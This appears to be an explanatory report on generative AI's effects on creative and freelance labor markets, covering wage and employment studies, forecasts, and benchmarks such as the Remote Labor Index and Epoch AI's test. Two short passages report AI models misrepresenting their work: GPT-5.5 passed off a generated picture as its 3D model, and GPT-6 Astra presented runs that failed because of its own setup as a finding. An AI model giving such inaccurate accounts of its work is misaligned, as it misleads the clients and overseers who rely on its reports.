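The effect on human authors could grow as AI books improve. In eight narrow categories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied, AI books received 89% fewer ratings than other books in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. The gap also narrowed between AI books and other books by the same author, so the change wasn't only due to better authors starting to use AI. In 2023, an author's AI books received about 35% fewer ratings than their other books, and most of the overall gap that year came from who was using AI.

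## Employment and wages outside the platforms

Few novelists or freelance copywriters are on a payroll, so they could lose much of their income without any change in government employment figures. Freelance platforms are also small relative to the labor market. Clients spent about $3.9 billion on Upwork in the year to September 2026, less than 0.04% of the more than $10 trillion that American employers pay each year in wages and salaries, and many Upwork freelancers live outside the United States. National figures are therefore a poor check on the platform studies, but they can show whether AI has affected people with staff jobs. Translators' share of American employment has clearly fallen. For other creative occupations, the evidence is weaker and mostly ends in 2024.

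### American artists up to 2024

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) compares more and less exposed artistic occupations from 2017 to 2024. It uses two official sources. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics come from employers and count payroll jobs. The American Community Survey questions households, so it also covers the self-employed. Makridis took exposure scores from the index by Eloundou and colleagues and estimated a separate effect for each year. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives some of the scores:

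| Occupation | Exposure score |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Art directors, producers and directors, disc jockeys | about 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27–0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

Earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to less exposed ones. In the employer data, the estimates were slightly positive but indistinguishable from zero. In the household survey, earnings in exposed occupations rose modestly in 2023, and part of the gain faded in 2024. In some versions of the analysis, employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations in 2023.

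Artists' working hours rose more clearly than their earnings, starting in 2022, and stayed higher through 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can't have started the rise. If hours grow faster than earnings, artists earn less per hour, which a study of annual earnings wouldn't show.

In an interview for the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Post-ChatGPT* (2026), Makridis called the earnings results "somewhat positive" because the standard errors were high, and cautioned that they cover only the early days of generative AI. The high standard errors also mean the data can't rule out a moderate loss.

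The exposure scores are a bigger problem when measuring effects on visual artists, because they estimate what a language model could do, and image generators replace a different kind of work. If text generators cut earnings by 5% in high-scoring occupations and image generators cut them by 5% in low-scoring ones, the study would find no effect, because earnings would have fallen equally in both groups.

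Performers are also an awkward comparison group for composers and animators. Dancers and actors lost much of their work in the pandemic and regained it afterward, which could make employment growth among composers and animators look weak by comparison in 2023. The Hollywood strikes that year could have had the opposite effect by reducing actors' work.

Neither official source tracks freelance artists closely. The employer statistics exclude freelancers, and each year's estimate draws on three years of survey responses, so a sudden drop would appear only gradually. The household survey records one occupation per person, which for someone with two jobs is the one that takes more hours, according to the National Endowment for the Arts. A teacher who used to illustrate children's books in the evenings is therefore counted as a teacher both before and after losing that work. An illustrator who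 takes an office job to make up for lost commissions is no longer counted as an artist, and the average earnings of the remaining artists may rise.

The occupational categories can also be broad. The Endowment groups fine artists, art directors and animators together. If each made up a third of the group and earned the same, a 15% fall in fine artists' earnings would lower the group's average by only 5%, which a small sample might not detect. Makridis's results make a collapse in artists' average earnings by 2024 unlikely, but they provide little evidence about illustrators or freelance designers.

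### Young employees at American companies

The most recent payroll evidence runs to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their study in August 2026 with records from the payroll processor ADP. Their sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021. They found no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, compared with about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

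Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment for this age group in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. This shortfall was 15% in data up to July 2025, so the gap is still widening. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

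The effect on total employment is small. People in this age group make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the 11% fall amounts to less than 1.1% of all jobs at these firms.

Firms mostly reduced this employment by hiring fewer young people. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. Using records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the researchers also found that youth employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the AI, and did not fall in the same way where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. This pattern suggests that AI played a role, since there is no obvious reason higher interest rates would produce it.

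Other causes could still explain much of the gap. The researchers estimated the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, then adjusted for other features of the occupations:

| Adjustment | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 |
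| All three | −8 (not significant) |

It is unclear whether to adjust the estimate for education. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case the adjusted figure is better. But AI may also be best at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

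Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was only about 2 percentage points in the national household survey, compared with 13 in the ADP sample, and the survey's gap could be due to chance. The two sources' estimates are much closer for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. This sector is relevant to creative work because it includes publishers, advertising agencies and design studios.

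But it also includes banks and software companies, and the main results don't separate junior copywriters or designers from other young workers. The researchers single out software development and customer support. Very few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so it largely misses small studios. The study is good evidence that entry-level office hiring has weakened in exposed occupations, but it can't show how much of that happened in creative jobs.

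### Danish employees who use chatbots

Payroll records don't usually show who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses surveys to identify chatbot users among Danish employees in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including journalists and marketing professionals. In late 2024, about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The study links their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compares chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation.

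Chatbot users whose employers encouraged their use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but this gap existed before ChatGPT and didn't change after its release. Across the 11 occupations, the estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also stayed within 2% of the level predicted by comparison with other workplaces.

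Earnings and employment showed no significant effect among marketing professionals or journalists. An effect might have been expected to appear first among marketing professionals, because they reported some of the largest time savings and many negotiate their pay individually. The estimates for these occupations are less precise than the averages, so the 2% limit doesn't apply to either one alone.

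Denmark has also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, including marketing, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut these jobs more than other firms did. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that firms' chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points, or just under a quarter of the decline. They suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

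A comparison between firms that use AI and firms that don't will miss any effect AI has on both. If readers get their news from chatbots instead of newspapers, a newspaper that bans AI loses as many readers as one that encourages it, and the measured effect is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such effects were small, since 99.5% of the non-users they surveyed said that chatbots hadn't affected their earnings. The survey reached only people who still worked in these occupations in June 2024, but the researchers also followed earlier employees of the same workplaces, including those who had left, and found no difference in their hours.

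The Danish results are the best evidence that AI had little effect on the pay and hours of existing staff by the end of 2024. They don't cover the more capable AI agents of 2025 and 2026, and because they come from records of employees' pay and hours, they leave out freelancers who supplied the same firms.

### Film, publishing and broadcasting

Average employment in the US film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting industries fell by 6.0% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2024, while it grew by 3.9% in other industries, according to *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries* (Palmedo, Lutes and Safner, 2026). This is a fall of about 9.5% relative to those other industries.

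The three researchers, who work at the US Copyright Office, don't attribute the decline to AI. Their figures count everyone in an industry, so they include a film studio's accountant but not a retailer's staff copywriter. The publishing figures include software publishers. Design firms are missing because the statistics combine them with law firms and consultants. The payroll records also exclude independent contractors.

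Their formal estimate, a loss of 1,432 jobs per industry in each state, is harder to use because it compares changes in the number of jobs instead of percentage changes. If a publishing industry with 10,000 workers and a hospital industry with 100,000 both grew by 3.9%, publishing would gain 390 jobs and hospitals 3,900. This method would record that as a loss of 3,510 jobs in publishing.

The 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors could also have reduced employment. Leaving out New York and California for the two quarters most affected barely changed the estimate, but that doesn't rule out an effect from a longer slump in film production. The industries only narrowly passed a test for parallel trends before 2023 (p = 0.089).

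Employers' demand for AI skills provides further, but weak, evidence of displacement. After generative AI arrived, each additional AI job advert in a metropolitan area was associated with about 4.6 fewer jobs for people aged 22 to 24 in these industries. The figure was already 3.7 before then, so young workers were doing worse where AI hiring was stronger even before employers could use ChatGPT.

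### Adobe's count of job posts

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that American job posts for creative professionals rose by 8%, from about 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026. But the first count came from three job sites, including Indeed, and the second came from the data company Revelio Labs, after Indeed changed its policy. The total number of posts Adobe collected fell by about 11%, from 28,000 to 25,000. The change of source could therefore explain the entire 8% rise. Even with a consistent source, a comparison of two months in different seasons would be weak evidence of a trend.

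Adobe sells AI tools to creative workers, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI is "redistributing" their work. It also benefits from its finding that the share of job posts asking for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%.

### Why freelancers lose work first

A company can cut its freelance budget long before it cuts any staff. Suppose it needs 1,000 hours of marketing work a month, of which six employees supply 900 and freelancers supply 100. This is what happens as AI reduces the hours needed, if the company gives its own employees priority:

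| Hours saved by AI | Hours still needed | Freelance hours | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 6 |
| 10% | 900 | 0 | 6 |
| 15% | 850 | 0 | 6, with 50 hours to spare |
| 25% | 750 | 0 | 5 |

When the time saved reaches 10%, freelancers have lost all their work and the payroll hasn't changed. At 15%, the staff's spare time adds up to a third of one person's month, which isn't enough to cut a job. If the saving grew by 10 percentage points a year, the freelancers would have no work left after one year, and the first staff job would be at risk only after two and a half years.

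The gap may be longer in practice. A manager can easily compare a freelancer's invoice for one task with the cost of using a chatbot, while an employee's salary covers many tasks. Dismissing an employee may also require notice or severance pay, and the company loses someone who knows its products. A freelance contract ends when the work is delivered, and the client can stop offering work without giving a reason. A company that needs fewer employees can also wait for someone to resign, which fits the ADP records.

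Translation followed the same order, with freelancers losing work years before employees did.

The order in the example depends on employees being able to do the freelancers' work and on the company not ordering more marketing when it gets cheaper. A company that is unsure how many people it will need might instead freeze hiring and use freelancers to cover the gap. AI would then reduce staff hiring first, and freelance demand could rise for a while.

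### Whether the work moved in-house

Some of the work that disappeared from platforms may have gone to clients' own employees. If a company hires a full-time writer instead of buying 150 hours of freelance writing a month, the platform loses business but total employment doesn't fall. The freelancer has still lost a client, but it would be a mistake to count the lost contracts as jobs destroyed by AI.

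There is some evidence that clients now do more of the work themselves. Creative workers told Adobe that they were making fewer social media posts because some clients generated their own. Danish marketing professionals told Humlum and Vestergaard that their new tasks included using AI to write marketing copy, social media posts and product descriptions, all of which freelancers also sell.

But these employees appear to have absorbed the work without working longer hours or gaining colleagues. Across all 11 occupations, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. If a marketing employee uses AI to write a set of product descriptions that used to take a freelancer 20 hours, and does it in three hours that AI saved elsewhere, the client has brought the work in-house. The 20 hours of paid human work have still been displaced, even though the employee writes the prompts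 and checks the result.

There is little American evidence that companies hired writers and designers to replace freelancers. Employment fell in publishing, film and broadcasting, and hiring of young people weakened across occupations exposed to AI. If Adobe's two counts of job posts were comparable, the rise between them would support the explanation that companies moved freelance work in-house.

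National employment figures can't rule out that clients replaced freelancers with employees, because the numbers involved are too small. Upwork's $106 million drop in quarterly client spending is $424 million at an annual rate. If clients had spent all of that on staff costing $80,000 each, they would have created about 5,300 jobs, spread over many occupations and countries, which is too few to show up in a national survey. A direct test would need each company's freelance spending and payroll side by side. Ramp's spending data show that firms paid platforms less, but not whom they hired. Existing employees using AI probably took over some of the lost platform work, and there is much less evidence that new employees did.

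## What the record implies for fast and slow forecasts

Clients posted fewer freelance writing jobs within months of ChatGPT's release, but the average earnings of American artists had not clearly fallen two years later. People who expect AI to automate most office work within a few years can cite the job posts, and people who expect it to take decades can cite the earnings. They disagree mainly about whether automation is limited by the quality of the AI, as the first group thinks, or by the time organizations need to put it to use, as the second group thinks.

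### The fast view

A client can stop buying blog posts without a plan to adopt AI. ChatGPT was free, needed no installation and wrote well enough for routine jobs, so demand shifted away from freelancers almost at once. Supporters of fast forecasts expect the same to happen wherever AI becomes good enough. They can also point out that losses have kept growing for translators on Upwork and for young workers in jobs exposed to AI at American companies.

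AI is also improving faster than it was when those losses began. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

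In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who holds this view, predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that unemployment could rise rapidly because many entry-level jobs might disappear, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

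Job adverts offer some evidence that the losses are spreading beyond freelance work. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) examined 34.8 million adverts from US public companies. It estimated each company's exposure to AI agents from how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of AI models. Each standard deviation of extra exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in job adverts over the next six months and 3.2% over nine. The six-month effect was 4.7% after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent. Non-senior jobs accounted for most of the drop.

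Share prices reflect what investors expect, so some of these companies may have cut hiring because their business was already in trouble. Tsyvinski did compare the exposure measure with what companies said about AI in their filings and earnings calls, and the two agreed. Even so, job adverts can fall steeply while the number of employees hardly changes.

### The slow view

Supporters of the slow view argue that freelance gigs are a poor model for the rest of the economy, because one person can switch to AI without anything else having to change. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims has to connect it to old records, decide who checks its decisions and who pays for its mistakes, and perhaps satisfy a regulator. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity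 did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around them.

Occupations shrink much more slowly than demand for their tasks does. In translation, for example, new freelance projects fell several times faster than the occupation's share of American employment.

National indicators mostly fit the slow view so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 signs that AI is transforming the economy, and seven of them showed no evidence of it as of May 2026. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes an international survey in which 78% of firms used AI but executives reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to add 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next three years, up from 0.2, which would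 raise output per worker by only about 1.8% in total.

A net figure can hide large changes in both directions. The World Economic Forum projects 89 million net new jobs by 2032, only 400,000 of them from AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Jobs & economy*. AI would also add a net 400,000 jobs if it created 20.4 million and destroyed 20 million.

Another argument for the slow view is that AI creates work for freelancers as well as taking it. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion. AI projects can also be larger even while the market shrinks, as Upwork's accounts show.

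In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil doubted the earliest dates but still gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 through an explosive increase in its own abilities.

Slow forecasts don't account well for customers who adopt AI before the employer does. Slow adoption inside a company protects its workers only as long as its customers have no cheaper alternative. A translation agency that doesn't use ChatGPT can still lose orders from clients who do, and novelists can lose sales to AI-generated books even if no workplace is reorganized.

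### How well forecasters have done

Experts dated some creative tasks long before ChatGPT. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the survey in 2016 and published it as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). These were the median forecasts for language:

| Milestone | Forecast |
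|---|---|
| Translate about as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 |
| Write a high school essay that earns a good grade | 2026 |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 |

AI started writing high school essays in 2022, about four years earlier than forecast. Asterisk still concludes that the experts got the overall pace "just right", while the blog Planned Obsolescence says that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. Both could be correct, because the 32 milestones also included folding laundry and playing the video game *Angry Birds*, which AI had not mastered at the time of Asterisk's article. The forecasts as a whole could therefore look accurate on average even if those for language were too slow.

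The translation forecast seems reasonable as a prediction about quality, but it would have misled translators about their income. Freelancers lost routine translation work after Google's neural upgrade in 2016 and 2017, about seven years before the forecast date. Their clients needed a machine that was good enough for the document at hand, not one that could match a fluent person on most kinds of text in most major languages.

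One self-published novel with substantial AI text sold more than 80,000 copies in a year. A person may have written most of it, so it doesn't show that AI reached the 2049 milestone early. But human authors can lose sales to such books even if AI couldn't have written them alone.

More recent forecasts have mostly been too low, by varying amounts. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. AI experts came closer than superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. Adoption also beat expectations. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

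Forecasts for 2025 look better in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI. The median forecaster expected a top score of 40% on a test of very hard mathematics, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was in cybersecurity, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

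This record is a reason to lean toward earlier forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It is weaker evidence about employment, because test scores can rise for years before employers cut jobs.

### Repeating the first year's loss

A crude way to forecast the loss of work is to assume that the first year's decline continues. Take a relative fall in posts of 25% over ten months, roughly what Teutloff and colleagues found for writing and translation. If demand keeps falling at the same percentage rate, the share left after three years is

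$$0.75^{36/10} \approx 0.355$$

so clients would have withdrawn about 64.5% of the work.

After two years, the same calculation gives a loss of 50%. The Online Labour Index shows that new translation projects on major platforms had by then fallen almost exactly that much. The match is partly luck, because the index shows an absolute fall, not a relative one.

After three years, the forecast seems far too high. Siddiq and Zhang found that translators on Upwork got 9.6% fewer new contracts between April 2025 and March 2026, relative to unexposed work. Even if the study's handling of periods without contracts halved its estimate, the true figure would be less than a third of the forecast 64.5%.

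But Siddiq and Zhang followed only freelancers who still had an Upwork profile in March 2026. Suppose 100 translators share 1,000 contracts, or 10 each. Contracts then fall to 355, and 60 translators close their accounts. The remaining 40 now average 8.9 contracts each, a loss of 11%. A market can therefore lose most of its work while the people who remain lose little. Nobody has measured how many translators left, so this example shows only that both results could be right.

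The starting figure is also an average over the months after ChatGPT's release, while the calculation treats it as the loss at the end of them. The same average could come from very different paths:

| Path with an average loss of 25% over ten months | Loss after 10 months | Loss after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate drop, then no change | 25% | 25% |
| A steady percentage decline | 45% | 89% |

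Liu and colleagues' monthly data show an immediate drop followed by further declines over the first nine months. In Siddiq and Zhang's estimates, translators' loss in the last four quarters was about 1.6 times the average for the first ten quarters. A single early drop would have made the two equal, while a steady decline would have made the later loss more than twice the average. Translators' losses therefore seem to have kept growing after the first nine months, but more slowly than a steady decline would imply.

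The decline could slow, because clients probably stop hiring people for the easiest jobs first, and the remaining jobs should be harder to replace. It could also speed up, because AI keeps improving and can do more of the jobs. A forecast with a constant percentage decline assumes that these two effects cancel out, but they may not.

### The Remote Labor Index

A more direct approach is to give AI paid work and see whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to do this with real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. That averages about 25 hours and $580 per project.

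AI agents receive the client's brief and files and have to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. In October 2025, Mazeika (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, reported a best rate of 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported much higher rates in July 2026:

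| AI model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at the index's launch | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

A 15.8% rate is about 38 of the 240 projects. Some of the increase came from a better setup, in which a second AI agent reviews each result and sends it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best AI available at the end of 2026.

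A client can save money with such an agent only by knowing which jobs to give it. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and completed 15.8% of them acceptably, each acceptable result would cost about $950, compared with the $580 value of an average project. The real cost would be lower because many attempts use less than the full budget, but the client would have to spend time finding the failures.

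Some failures are hard to spot. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of the finished room. The picture came from an image generator and did not show the model. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators, and the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did.

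METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete is a poor way to predict when creative work will be automated. Task length is a useful summary of AI's ability on software because tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, though, AI did no worse on long projects than on short ones. It could produce digital art that takes a person hours but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

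This finding also affects how to read the early losses on freelance platforms, where clients cut back most on short jobs. Short jobs are usually cheaper and easier to describe and check, so a client risks less by trying AI on them. That lower risk may explain the pattern better than AI's ability does.

The automation rate can understate or overstate displacement. It may be too low because some clients accept work they know is worse, as the marketer did when he replaced his writer with ChatGPT. The projects are also much larger than the "About us" pages and product descriptions that AI took over first. But every project comes with a complete brief. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such well-defined, self-contained tasks leave out much of what professionals do, so even a high score would not mean that AI could replace them.

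### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried to cover more of an ordinary job by testing AI on tasks its own employees do regularly. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored each result against a list of requirements that employees would have to meet. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

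That counts as a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but made a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

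In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models in a second round in November met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Fable's score was 17 points higher than about a month earlier, but the tasks or grading may have changed, so the two rounds may not be comparable.

Meeting most of the requirements may be worth little if a client needs all of them. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and AI has the same independent chance of meeting each one:

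| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real mistakes aren't independent, so the exact numbers don't apply to Epoch's tasks. But the pattern helps explain how AI can improve for years with little effect on employment and then take over a task quickly. Epoch, for example, dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

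Epoch's standard matters more for fully automating a job than for reducing paid hours. A flawed draft that an employee can correct in an hour may replace a day of freelance work, as with post-editing in translation. The test also covers only one research organization, whose work may be harder than average office work.

### Which features of creative gigs other work shares

The freelance jobs that disappeared first had four features in common. Workers could do them remotely, and clients could separate them from the rest of the business, check the results easily and tolerate a few errors. The speed of those losses is most relevant to forecasts for work with the same features.

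Remote work is common outside the creative occupations, and AI can deliver a spreadsheet or a reply to a customer as easily as a product description, though it can't do physical work such as repairing a roof. But few remote jobs are easy to separate into single tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify a task by how much knowledge it requires, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it needs. They call a task complex if it is demanding in at least three of these ways. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed tested AI on simple tasks, so there is much less evidence about the complex work that fills many professional jobs.

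The cost of checking and the cost of errors can be combined. Let $F$ be the fee for a person, $t$ the cost of the AI tool, $k$ the cost of checking its work, $p$ the additional chance that an error gets through and $L$ the loss if it does. AI is cheaper when

$$F > t + k + pL$$

If a writer charges $15 for a product description that AI can produce for $2, including checking, a 5% chance of an error that costs $20 in returned goods raises the expected cost of AI to only $3. An engineer might charge $800 to calculate whether a balcony is safe. AI can do the calculation for almost nothing, but having a second engineer check it costs $300. If there is still an extra 0.5% chance of a mistake that would cost $200,000, the expected cost of using AI is $1,300, so the builder keeps the engineer.

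The second case can change without the tool getting cheaper. If better AI cuts the extra chance of a mistake to 0.1%, the total drops to $500. But the builder might still have to hire an engineer if the law requires a signature, as it does for some legal translations.

Software work has most of the features that made creative gigs vulnerable. Programmers work remotely, and they can divide a program into parts and test each one automatically. Errors can be expensive, but tests catch many before a customer does. Customer support by text is similar, since most conversations are short and separate, and a company can pass the difficult ones to a person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues highlight declines in young workers' employment in both occupations.

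A marketing manager may stop writing product descriptions within a month of getting a good tool but still have other work, such as negotiating with suppliers. The first year of freelance losses is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast the manager's writing tasks could disappear, but not to how long the job will last.

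## Which early signs predicted who lost work

Researchers have rated occupations by their exposure to automation since at least 2013, and creative markets provide other early signs of who will lose work, such as falling prices. No study has compared these signs on the same workers over the same period, so the evidence comes from separate tests, many of them weak.

### What a fair test requires

A sign can work as a forecast only if it was available before the work disappeared and ranks occupations or tasks roughly in the order of their later losses. Researchers must also have chosen it before seeing who lost work, because if they compare job losses with 100 irrelevant features of occupations, about five will seem to predict the losses at the usual 5% significance level.

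Hindsight is a problem even in careful studies. Teutloff and colleagues classified freelance work as substitutable only afterward, with help from GPT-4o, whose training text may have included reports of writers losing clients. Their results show that substitutable work suffered, but they don't show that anyone could have identified it in advance.

A useful sign should also predict job losses better than extrapolating past trends. According to Anthropic (2026), the US government's occupational forecasts have added little to such extrapolation. A prominent estimate cited there found about a quarter of American jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Extrapolation would have failed for American translators, whose numbers were still growing shortly before their share of employment dropped.

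### Frey and Osborne's ratings from 2013

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other experts judged 70 occupations by hand, and a statistical model extended those judgments to the rest using nine features of each occupation. Two of the features, originality and knowledge of the fine arts, represented creative intelligence, which Frey and Osborne regarded as a barrier to automation.

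Writers and authors therefore got a probability of about 4%, as did fine artists, a category that includes illustrators. Graphic designers got 8%, and interpreters and translators 38%. The ratings correctly put translators at greater risk than the others, but they would have badly misled an illustrator who took 4% to mean safety. One reason is that clients often don't pay for originality, especially when buying routine copy or stock images.

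Frey and Osborne's ratings were more accurate outside creative work. They gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, and the number of clerks has since fallen. More generally, occupations they rated as high or moderate risk had weaker employment growth between 2019 and 2024 than those they rated as low risk.

### How exposure scores ranked creative work

The two best-known exposure scores for language models both appeared in March 2023. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, started from 52 human abilities, such as written expression and arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers had rated how closely each ability is related to language modeling. An occupation's score is the weighted average

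$$E_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}{\sum_j L_{jk} I_{jk}}$$

where $A_j$ is the rating for ability $j$, and $L_{jk}$ and $I_{jk}$ measure how prevalent and important that ability is in occupation $k$. If a job relied equally on written expression, rated 0.9, and hand steadiness, rated 0.1, its score would be 0.5.

This method works poorly for illustrators. It lowers their score because they rely on a steady hand, but an image generator can replace their drawings without one. Felten and colleagues also gave image generation no weight in this version. They added a separate image score in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023), nine months after Midjourney opened to the public.

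Telemarketers came first in the language ranking, followed mostly by college teachers of subjects such as English literature and history. Judges also made the top 20, but writers and translators did not. An earlier version of the index, from 2021, gave equal weight to ten kinds of AI, including image generation and game playing. The correlation between the two versions is 0.979, so changing which kinds of AI the index covered barely changed the scores. The scores are probably better at separating desk work from physical work than at separating translators from judges.

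Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks instead of abilities, which worked better for language. Their human raters ranked interpreters and translators as the most directly exposed to a language model, with creative writers close behind. But the estimated share of American workers with at least half of their tasks exposed depends heavily on the tools assumed, ranging from about 3% with a language model alone to as much as 49% with additional software and other generative models.

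Siddiq and Zhang's version of this score for Upwork can be set beside changes in job posts on other platforms:

| Work | Exposure score | Change in posts relative to less affected work |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.80 | −23% for Western European languages |
| Creative writing | 0.67 | No significant decline for fiction |
| Copywriting, articles and blogs | 0.62 | −20% for blog content |
| Editing and proofreading | 0.53 | No significant decline for editing |
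| Web development | 0.31 | −21% for software, app and web development combined |
| Graphic design and logos | 0.00 | −18% |

The changes for translation, fiction, blogs and editing come from Teutloff and colleagues, and the other two from Demirci and colleagues. The score correctly predicted losses in translation and blog writing, wrongly predicted them in fiction and editing, and failed to predict them in graphic design. The comparison is rough because the categories don't match exactly and the studies used different baselines. Researchers also disagree about how much design work disappeared.

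Exposure scores have been better at broad distinctions, such as the one Liu and colleagues drew between affected and unaffected freelance submarkets. But Liu and colleagues classed most submarkets as affected, so the distinction gives freelancers little help in choosing a submarket.

Both scores also came out more than three months after ChatGPT's release, when clients had already cut back on writing. They could still have been used to predict later losses, but only the 2021 index was available before the release. Felten and colleagues use the word "exposure" because AI might replace a worker or help one, and they don't claim that a high score means job losses.

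### Levanon's test on American employment

In August 2026, the economist Gad Levanon compared both scores with changes in American payroll employment, using the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which cover about 1.1 million workplaces. He first adjusted for employment changes in the industries that employ each occupation. For example, if the number of designers fell by 3% while the industries that employ them shrank by 1%, designers lost about 2% relative to those industries.

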